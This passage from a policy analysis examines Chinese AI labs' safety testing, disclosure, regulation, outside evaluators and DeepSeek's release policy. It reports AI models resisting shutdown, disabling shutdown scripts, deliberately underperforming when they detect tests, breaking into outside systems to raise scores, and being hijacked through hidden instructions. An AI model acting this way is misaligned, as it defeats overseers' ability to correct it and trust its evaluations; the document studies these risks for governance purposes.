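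Labs can also pay outsiders to test their models, and a small industry now sells this service. In 2025 Concordia launched a platform that tracks models from 15 developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Its *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* argues that developers' assessments of their own models are not standardised or independently verified. In September 2026 Concordia worked with Z.ai on the risks of its open models. Tencent then brought in Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, to examine Hy4. DeepSeek paid Concordia to test V4 Pro and agreed not to revise or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*.

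DeepSeek paid for Concordia's report and gave up the right to suppress it, which is good evidence for this view. Concordia reported that V4 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, and Ynet thought that this finding alone would make it harder for DeepSeek to enter foreign markets. A company that cared only about short-term sales would probably not have agreed to this arrangement. DeepSeek may have judged that buyers trust a company more if it publishes bad news, which is how the mechanism is supposed to work.

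Evaluation firms can put pressure on labs that have not hired them. Fangcun tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the public interface, without money, free computing power or special access from DeepSeek, and published the results ten days after the model came out. Publishing such results is also good advertising for a young firm. Li says the faster the industry grows, the more it needs third parties, though he has an interest in that being true.

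A commercial market for testing should produce outside evaluation and more published results, but a firm that depends on fees from a few labs may hesitate to offend them. DeepSeek's promise protected one report, but it left the company free to choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Tests can also come too late to affect a release, as Concordia's did when it reported in late November on an August version of V4 Pro. Neither Concordia nor Fangcun can see what a lab's agents do inside the company unless the lab gives them access.

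### Almost two years with few results

Most of these motives already existed when the companies signed their pledges in December 2024. Labs had foreign customers, some researchers were worried, and British evaluation software was available. If private incentives were enough, results should have followed fairly soon.

Nine Chinese companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, by SemiAnalysis's count, and only nine of those models had a published safety result at or before launch. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* adds that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The overall count is a little unfair, because it starts years before the pledges and presumably includes many minor models. The finding about frontier models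 is harder to excuse, even if the labs tested some of them privately.

Defenders of the labs can reply that the labs' models were not yet dangerous. Even Transformer, which called DeepSeek's apparent failure to test V3.2 extremely irresponsible, wrote that the model probably wasn't capable enough to do serious harm. But it pointed out that a lab needs tests to discover when a model has become dangerous. The reply can therefore justify going without strong safeguards for a time, but not going without tests.

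The excuse that Chinese models are not yet capable enough to need safeguards is also weaker for 2026 than for 2025. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, or roughly level with the best American models of August 2025. By then the leading American developers were already adding protections against biological misuse. If DeepSeek's lag in biology was similar, the excuse stopped applying to it around the spring of 2026. CAISI measured general capability, so the lag in biology may have been longer.

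The labs did not visibly change their safety practices that spring. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published the weights in August, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the other changes came in the autumn. The timing looks more like a response to incidents than a steady response to growing capabilities, although Chinese officials were also active in those months.

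Biology is probably the best place to test the two explanations. Customers will not pay for biological safeguards, and the Chinese commerce ministry's draft export ban, as Ding and Anderson describe it, concerns attacks on infrastructure, government networks and military targets. A future Tencent model might reach the company's own threshold for high biological risk when no rule requires Tencent to act. If Tencent publishes the result and keeps the weights private until it has a safeguard that still works after the model is downloaded, the reply about weak models will look honest. If it raises the threshold, stops reporting the test or publishes the weights anyway, the sceptics will have been right about the pledges.

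Some evidence might be available sooner. If DeepSeek published the frontier-risk evaluation it reportedly completed in 2025, including its dates and methods, outsiders could see whether the company had reason to think its models were harmless at the time.

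## The view that Beijing decides, and what its rules now require

Chinese labs test thoroughly for forbidden political content and publish little about catastrophic risks. People who hold the third view think this is because the state checks for political offences but not for help with weapons. They expect labs to test for catastrophic risks once Beijing demands it, however fierce the competition, but to do little more than it demands.

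Few dispute that the state has so far given priority to controlling information. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, cite a legal study that found that China's binding AI rules consistently emphasize content safety, and an Asia Society analysis that ranked control of information first among the government's concerns. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the Communist Party's focus on information content "unwavering", even though its technical advisers have become more worried about loss of control and the abuse of open models.

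### One model's route to the Chinese public

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued Interim Measures for generative AI that have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered in China that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Article 17 requires a company to register its model with the regulators and pass a security assessment before release. Article 4 requires the model to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and be reasonably transparent and reliable.

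A national standard in force since November 2025 sets numerical criteria for these aims. It is formally only recommended, but it supports the filing and assessment of public services, so a lab that ignores it takes a risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

Before training, the start-up takes a random sample from each source of data it wants to use. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. After collecting, it samples again and drops any source over the limit, then filters everything that remains. When an assessor inspects at least 4,000 items of the training text by hand, 96 per cent should be acceptable. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98 per cent should be.

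Next the start-up tests the trained model. It writes at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out 31 kinds of bad output, and updates them every month. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers, taken before any filtering, must contain none of the 31. The start-up also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should not. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.

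Eight of the 31 kinds of output concern political and social order, nine discrimination, five commercial violations, seven the rights of individuals and two reliability. None mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. An official could interpret "endangering national security" broadly enough to cover a recipe for nerve gas, but the start-up can fill its question bank without including a question that asks for one.

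As Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure, the start-up then has to give the authorities documents covering its training data, its rules for data labelers, and its plan for monitoring the service. It also has to show that its model passes the assessment on the 31 risks. Developers do the testing themselves, but regulators decide whether to approve the registration. After launch, the start-up has to monitor what users type, suspend those who persist with forbidden requests, and repeat its assessment after any important update.

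The regulators can delay product releases. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were much shorter.

Labs help to write the rules, so "Beijing decides" is still a little too simple. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax are all listed among the drafters of the standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter provisions, given "cutthroat competition" and how quickly companies release new models. If CSET is right, competition weakens some government rules as well as voluntary safeguards.

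### What the procedure misses

The standard covers services that generate content for the public. If the start-up only uploads its weights to a foreign platform, it publishes a file, and other companies run the services. If it also offers the model in China, the filtered training data will affect the published weights too, but the keyword lists and monitoring apply only to the hosted service. No step in this procedure checks whether someone who downloads the weights could retrain the model to attack a power station. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* paper, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that presents open-source exemptions as a prominent feature of Chinese AI regulation.

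A model that only the lab's staff use also falls outside the standard, because it generates nothing for the public. A Chinese lab could therefore have an accident like OpenAI's in July 2026 with a model that no regulator has assessed. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that China's frontier AI rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), she said the system depends mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government".

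The drafters knew about the missing risks, because a precursor of the standard, published in February 2024, told developers to pay close attention to AI that might replicate itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. None of these is on the list of 31. The committee may have thought that nobody yet knew how to turn them into a test with a pass mark. That reason is weaker now that the Shanghai AI Laboratory runs such tests.

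### The instruments of 2026

From May 2026, official bodies paid much more attention to these risks. Most of what they produced did not bind the labs.

| Instrument | Date | Legal force in mid-November 2026 | Bearing on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Government policy with unclear legal force | Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour |
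| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Recommendations | Describes deception, hidden abilities and resistance to shutdown |
| Additions to the export-control catalogue | 16 October 2026 | Draft | Would ban exports of offensive cyber tools and require licences for the largest or leading models |
| Interim export registration | 16 October 2026 | Binding from the first day | Companies must register certain transfers abroad |
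| Planning commission's statement | Early November 2026 | Statement of intent | Promises faster safety standards for developers |

The CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry jointly issued the agent policy. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and says users should know what an agent has decided on its own and keep the final say. The Standard describes these provisions as requirements, but an inspector would struggle to show that a lab had failed to "improve" its ability to stop an agent. The content standard, by contrast, sets a figure of 90 per cent that inspectors can check.

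A stricter rule on agents may follow. China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, believes it would be the first in the world. If the standard covers agents that labs use internally, it would close one of the largest gaps in the filing procedure.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows how far official thinking has moved. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drew it up under the CAC's guidance. It describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed a test, and models that broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that self-improving AI may develop faster than people can foresee or control. It notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every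 copy.

The same document calls innovation the "first priority". It grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. There are five levels, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. An appendix on agents advises that each have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a human approve risky actions. But no test result requires a lab to add a safeguard or withhold a model. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the stated aim is to build consensus. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who described the contents as recommendations.

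Catastrophic risk has joined a long list of official concerns without replacing the older ones. OhmyNews points out that the framework also covers illegal information that threatens ideological security, and that it counts foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips among the "inherent" risks of AI.

A lab would still be unwise to ignore the framework. According to OhmyNews, the committee's frameworks feed into national standards, then into rules for each industry, and finally into companies' own procedures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence. These documents have included wording on loss of control since 2024, but by November 2026 it had not led to a binding limit on what a model may do.

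### The export draft

The commerce and science ministries' draft of 16 October 2026 comes closest to a rule about dangerous capabilities. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of exports that are banned or need a licence. Fourteen would be banned outright, including AI tools for attacking infrastructure, government networks or military targets. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* also lists the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for national defence and similar settings.

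Other leading models would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would be covered if it met any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or "global leading capability". No Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much. Four had reached the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The third means ranking in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including overall performance, usage, training efficiency and safety, so a model could need a licence because it was among the ten safest.

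The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The licence conditions do not fit this purpose very well, because they are mostly based on size and success. A huge harmless model would need a licence, while a small one that was good at designing pathogens might not. ChinaTalk argues that the controls on frontier models are mainly about protecting intellectual property, which seems right. The cyber ban is different, because a company must find out what its tool can do to know whether the ban applies.

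Under the 2020 catalogue, companies whose exports needed a licence had to get preliminary approval before they negotiated and a final permit before they transferred anything, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). The new draft is less strict about open models. It exempts technology that is already public and would give open-source exports streamlined procedures such as automatic licences, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company that owned the servers might get an automatic licence too. If officials grant such licences without asking for test results, they will have a list of powerful open models but no evidence of how dangerous they are.

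The draft might reduce testing in the short run. Because it would exempt weights that are already public, labs have an incentive to rush out large models before the final version, as ChinaTalk points out. An export rule also doesn't cover the sale of the same model to a criminal inside China.

Ding and Anderson still described all this as a draft on 17 November, a month after it appeared. Only the interim registration took effect immediately. A company must register before it sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or before a foreign buyer takes control of the company. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing model weights. Companies must judge for themselves whether the requirement applies to them, and registration involves no safety test.

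In its November statement, the planning commission went further on timing, promising to embed security measures while developers are still building their models. The filing procedure checks most of their work later. But the commission promised only standards and ethical guidelines, so it is still unknown what labs will have to do.

### Two bodies without the power to stop a release

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with the government, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. For its 2026 round it invited companies to register, scheduled the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and publicity for the results. The tests cover AI agents and models that write code, among other things. This could help a lab that wants to show customers results from an outside body.

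However, a lab that expects to do badly can presumably decline the invitation. ChinAI also notes that CAICT has anonymised most of its past results, which spares low-scoring companies much of the embarrassment. Nothing in ChinAI's account suggests that CAICT can demand an unreleased model or block its release. A CAICT certificate is therefore better evidence of a lab's willingness to take part than of how it compares with labs that stayed away.

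The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad. Singer and colleagues thought its leaders' claims of government support were credible, although the exact relationship was unclear. They also saw signs that its members might be influencing China's leaders. Such influence could matter a great deal when officials write rules, but in mid-2025 the association was not equipped to check whether labs followed them. Its international role may also shrink, since Geopolitechs expects a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to become China's main channel for international work on AI.

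### A proposal to use the emergency system

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to add catastrophic risk to the existing procedure. Four of the six work at Chinese universities. Their proposal starts from a system that Chinese officials already use for floods and epidemics. China's emergency law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in April Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response for AI.

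A safety framework would belong in the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. During prevention, a lab would name several dangerous capabilities that its current model lacks and commit to a safeguard for each. During monitoring, it would test its models regularly to see whether they were approaching those capabilities. If something went wrong, the lab would restrict access and report the incident, then investigate and revise its plans. Companies that rent out computing power could also watch for models copying themselves onto the companies' machines.

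To give this legal force, regulators would approve a registration only if the lab had a safety framework and the model had passed dangerous-capability tests. They would add the framework to the documents the lab must already keep, and the tests to the assessment of the 31 risks. For example, they could require every new frontier model to take the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests. They could let each lab set its own thresholds, as California does, or set the thresholds themselves.

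This is a sensible proposal, partly because it needs no new agency. Zhang and colleagues admit that it would work less well against unforeseen risks, that labs might under-report what they find, and that officials might impose rigid requirements. Using the registry also leaves a gap, because labs register models to offer them to the public. Models used only by a lab's own staff would avoid both the new tests and the old ones, and so could weights published abroad if the lab didn't offer the model in China. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future AI law could contain similar duties, and a law could cover every frontier model from the start of training.

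### Would rules on catastrophic risk work as well?

Supporters of the third view have a good precedent in the content rules. The CAC made companies wait for months in 2023, and a standards committee wrote a test with a pass mark for something as vague as socialist values. Zhang and colleagues take the numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators would also be willing to set standards for capabilities.

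But content is much easier to police than dangerous capabilities. Anyone with the app can ask a forbidden question and photograph the answer. A regulator needs biologists, careful comparisons and a lot of time to find out whether a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and the answer may still be uncertain. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test (evaluation awareness), so even an honest official could approve a dangerous model because it scored well.

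The pass mark would also have to change. Censors can tolerate a model that gives politically embarrassing answers one time in ten, and filters will catch some of them. But if a model gives usable help with a nerve agent at that rate, an attacker can get it by repeating the request. Content rules also apply mainly to services in China, which companies can correct quickly, whereas a rule on open weights has to work before the weights are published.

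The state's motives differ too. Forbidden political content threatens the Party directly, and suppressing it does little economic harm. A strict rule on frontier models could slow companies that the state wants to succeed. Zhang and colleagues cite a legal scholar who argues that the Chinese government's roles as regulator, investor and customer conflict. This conflict was obvious in 2026, when Beijing was pushing AI into every industry while its standards committee warned about losing control of it.

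These interests conflict least over cyberattacks. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Earlier in the year, regulators had quickly restricted OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security fears. The October draft would also ban exports of offensive cyber tools. Official frameworks mention biological risk, but no comparable ban has been drafted for it. If the state's priorities determine what labs test, the labs' cyber tests should improve much faster than their biological ones.

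China's existing regulatory system could probably enforce rules about documents and procedures. Officials can check whether a lab has published a safety framework, reports incidents and monitors its agents. Rules requiring tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to enforce, because a lab that wants approval will be tempted to choose easy questions, and the regulator needs enough expertise to notice. Beijing's success in enforcing censorship is good evidence that Chinese labs would formally comply with a testing rule, but much weaker evidence that the tests would detect dangerous capabilities.

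## What the labs have promised and published

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Z.ai doesn't seem to have done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, lists no published framework for the company as of 3 June 2026. The commitments carried no penalty, so Z.ai lost little except credibility by missing the deadline.

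### The Chinese pledges of December 2024

Many more Chinese companies signed the domestic version. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists 17 initial signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Z.ai, MiniMax (under its registered name, Shanghai Xiyu) and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot is not on the list.

The signatories make six promises. They will appoint a leader and a specialised team for AI safety, and define "realistic" baselines for risk. They will have experts attack their models in simulations before each release or update. They will protect training data and users' data, and look for security holes in the systems that run their models. They will also tell the public what their models can do and what risks they carry, and study the risks of newer technology such as agents and robots.

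The testing promise commits labs to red-teaming every model before release and again with every update. It is much less strict about what they test. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, health care, finance and law. The text doesn't mention biological weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks. A company could keep the promise by checking that its model gives sound medical advice, without testing whether the model could help someone spread a disease.

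Singer was right that the pledges resemble the Seoul commitments in their talk of safety teams, red-teaming and openness. The big difference is that no Chinese signatory promises to hold back a model that crosses its risk baseline. This baseline is the nearest equivalent of a Seoul threshold, and each company defines its own. A company could also satisfy the disclosure promise with a paragraph in its terms of service, because the pledges let it inform the public of risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means.

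The pledges have no deadline and don't require signatories to report progress. The signatories call them "self-discipline" and describe this as key to earning the trust of the global community, so they evidently had foreign opinion in mind as well as the industry ministry that guides the alliance.

The most visible follow-up to the pledges is CAICT's safety benchmark, although it is eight months older than they are. CAICT has a leading role in the alliance, and ChinAI reports that the two work together to get companies to take part in the benchmark. ChinAI also judged it the best of three Chinese evaluations for regular updates. But most of its results are anonymous, so outsiders generally can't use it to tell which signatories have kept their promise.

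### Counting what the labs disclose

SemiAnalysis's count of 857 releases up to 15 September 2026 is the broadest survey of what Chinese labs publish about safety. It covers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Baidu and StepFun. Of the 857 releases, 31 (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result. The main figures below come from the Indian Express, and the second and fourth rows are calculated from them by subtraction.

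| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A result for the specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result for the specific model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a matching result nor complete silence | 13 | 1.5% |

News reports of the review do not explain the last 13, which are too few to change the overall finding. Most likely, the companies disclosed something about safety that did not meet the counting rule, such as a general statement or a result that SemiAnalysis could not tie to one model.

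According to the Arabic news site Arab48, SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, resistance to attack, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A release counted if it reported a result on any one of these subjects, but not if the company only made a general claim that it had trained or evaluated the model for safety. Because a score for rude language counts as much as a test of whether the model can help make a pathogen, the number of releases with published dangerous-capability tests must be 31 or fewer, and is probably much smaller.

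The count is strict about variants, because SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship's result to other sizes and versions of the same model. If a lab releases a model in eight sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest, it scores one out of eight. This lowers the scores of companies like Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models in many sizes. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their shares, because companies name and divide their releases differently. The total also includes 116 research models, many of which probably needed no test for dangerous capabilities.

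Removing the research models would change the share little, from 3.6 per cent to at most 4.2 per cent, even if all 31 results belonged to the 741 product models. Removing variants could change it far more. If only one release in ten was a flagship and all 31 results belonged to flagships, the labs would have published a result for about 36 per cent of their flagships, and for about 10 per cent by the time of launch. These proportions are invented, but they show that 3.6 per cent is a poor estimate of how often the labs report on the models that matter most. The finding that no major Chinese developer had published cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests for a frontier text model is more useful, because variants cannot explain it.

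SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports with some of their major models, but they also release small and specialised versions, each of which the same rule would count separately. The American share would almost certainly be higher, but the review does not show whether it would be closer to 20 per cent or 80.

The review also cannot show what the labs tested privately. DeepSeek says in a public document on its training methods that it runs safety evaluations and attacks its own models, which fits the South China Morning Post's report of an unpublished evaluation in 2025. Both accounts would be true whether DeepSeek tested thoroughly or ran only a few quick checks.

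Individual disclosures are just as uneven. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a statistic from DeepSeek's technical papers showing that attackers got past its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering number. By contrast, CAISI noted in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on agent-security benchmarks, which include attacks that take over an agent through instructions hidden in emails or documents.

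The labs also say little about training data. DeepSeek earned a point on only four of the first 15 questions, all about data, in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. It did explain that it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe copyright. That list fairly closely matches what the Chinese content rules cover, and it leaves out hacking manuals and dangerous biology. Details about filtering would be especially useful from an open-weight lab, because filtering training data is one of the few safeguards that remain after someone downloads a model.

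### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its summer 2026 index compares Chinese companies with American ones, which SemiAnalysis did not do. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June and gave it to seven researchers and governance experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded the companies against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

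The indicators fall into six groups:

- Risk assessment concerns the tests a company has actually run on its flagship models, including how hard it tried to bring out dangerous abilities and whether outsiders took part.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks concerns how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is responsible for this.
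- Existential safety asks for a credible plan to control far more capable systems, together with internal monitoring and research.
- Governance covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing includes publishing the instructions a model runs under, reporting incidents and signing voluntary commitments.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
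|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, the most relevant column here. They did better on current harms, with Z.ai and Alibaba scoring above Meta. These results are roughly what one would expect from companies that work hard on the content their regulator checks and much less on dangerous capabilities.

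Nationality explains only part of the ranking. Elon Musk's xAI ranked below Z.ai and Alibaba, and the French company Mistral ranked last. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well above all the others, but a Chinese company that matched them would still get a C. Even those three got poor marks for existential safety, and the institute found that they and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line.

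Some of the Chinese companies' marks are for obeying the law. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a D- for safety frameworks even though neither had published one. The institute says their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, and it describes deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Reviewers for the previous edition, from December 2025, praised binding Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting, along with voluntary national standards for managing risk, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The summer grades may therefore slightly overstate what these companies would do without government pressure.

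Other criteria work against Chinese companies. The information-sharing grade includes credit for reporting under a G7 process and for signing the EU's code of practice, and a Chinese company has less reason to do either than an American one. Z.ai and the four leading American companies answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so reviewers had to judge those two on public material. An F in risk assessment may sometimes go to a company that ran tests but didn't publish the results.

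The trend up to June was not encouraging. DeepSeek fell from D to F between the winter and summer editions, and Z.ai from D to D-, while Alibaba stayed at D-. OpenAI also slipped, from C+ to C. Z.ai indicated in the winter that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but six months later it still received an F in that category. However, the institute called Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers and said it had some protection against threats from models used inside the company. It also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

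The institute stopped collecting evidence for these grades before the attack on Hugging Face and six months before DeepSeek published its risk policy. It did not grade Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek's policy is a 12-page summary in the transparency section of its website. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies both when DeepSeek publishes a model's weights and when it offers a model through its own website and developer interface. The fullest account of the policy comes from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

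In each of the four areas, DeepSeek begins by asking what a new model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel can reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Asking about inclination separates it from ability, which people often confuse with it. Liu gives DeepSeek's own example that a model able to deceive people differs from one that also tends to do so.

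DeepSeek then compares the model with two sets of reference models, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models. The comparison puts the model at one of three levels in each area of risk.

| Level | Where the model stands in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Complete the applicable safety assessments |
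| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier set | Analyse the risk against its red lines, apply its safeguards strictly, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's explicit approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier set | Show that the remaining risk is below the red line by a margin that it has documented internally |

A red line is the point at which DeepSeek considers a risk unacceptable. At L2, DeepSeek should prefer safeguards that still work after people download the weights, such as filtering the training data, to filters on its own servers. Liu reports that open-weight releases at L2 and above, including L3, also need the committee's approval.

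For example, DeepSeek might train a model that matches the best closed models at finding software flaws but trails the best open models in biology. The model would be at L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) emphasises that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine which conditions apply, so a model that was mediocre overall but excellent at hacking would still face the strictest ones. If DeepSeek could not show a sufficient margin for cyberattacks, it would have to keep the weights private, but it might still offer the model on its website.

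The tests without service-level filters seem to apply at every level. Zhidongxi lists them among the conditions for L2, but Liu and TechNode report that the tests cover every model whose weights DeepSeek plans to publish. This makes more sense, because DeepSeek could hardly know that a model belonged at L1 without testing what a downloader would get. It is unclear whether DeepSeek will also test what an attacker could do by retraining the model.

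For each kind of harm, DeepSeek then records how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and what the release would add by itself and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the release does not go ahead. DeepSeek could delay the model, substitute another version or restrict some of its abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

The AI ethics committee, which DeepSeek first disclosed in this document, oversees all of this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. Most of the people who approve a risky release will therefore work for the company that wants to make it, and some will come from the teams that build and sell the model. American labs have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute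 urged OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its safety advisers, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

DeepSeek can apply the levels without first settling how dangerous a model is in absolute terms, but a model's level depends on what other labs have already released. If Alibaba published a stronger open model the week before, a DeepSeek model bound for L2 could drop to L1 and escape the red-line analysis without being any less dangerous. It is often reasonable to argue that a single release adds little risk when anyone can already download a better model. That argument is less reassuring when several labs use each other's models as the reference, which is how Stelling and colleagues feared that standards could fall together. This problem matters a great deal for a lab that usually trails the frontier.

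The red lines are supposed to prevent this, but they rest mainly on expert judgement, and an L1 model is exempt from the red-line analysis. Vague thresholds are common elsewhere too. The institute advised Anthropic, its top scorer, to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

DeepSeek promises to protect its systems against theft of the weights and unauthorised access, but the policy's levels cover only what it releases through the two channels. They don't cover an agent that only DeepSeek's engineers use. OpenAI's accident in July involved that kind of internal use, and the institute had already advised OpenAI to evaluate such risks before using a model widely inside the company.

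### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card will identify the model and its licence and describe its intended uses, known limits and training data. It will also confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain the decision to release the model.

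This is probably the easiest promise in the policy to verify, because anyone can check whether the next few cards contain the promised details. A missing or empty card would be an early sign that DeepSeek did not mean it. Under SemiAnalysis's counting rule, a summary with specific findings counts as a published result, but a bare statement that DeepSeek had evaluated the model does not. If DeepSeek keeps the promise, each of its new general-purpose models should therefore join the small group with a published result by launch.

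Open weights also let researchers check a lab's reported test results. Once DeepSeek publishes a model, they can download it, run it without filters and see whether they get similar results. They cannot do this with a closed American model unless the company gives them special access. If DeepSeek's model card reported that a model gave little help with cyberattacks and an independent laboratory found otherwise, the disagreement would be public within weeks. But by then thousands of people might have the weights, and DeepSeek could not undo the release.

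Outsiders can't see most of the decision. DeepSeek chooses the reference models and documents the safety margin internally. If it published the weights of an L3 model, outsiders would know that it claimed a margin, but they might not learn how wide the margin was or whether anyone on the committee objected. They might never hear about a model that it held back. Even a company that practises restraint would therefore find it hard to prove. Exame points out that DeepSeek has not named any model that it will keep closed because of the policy.

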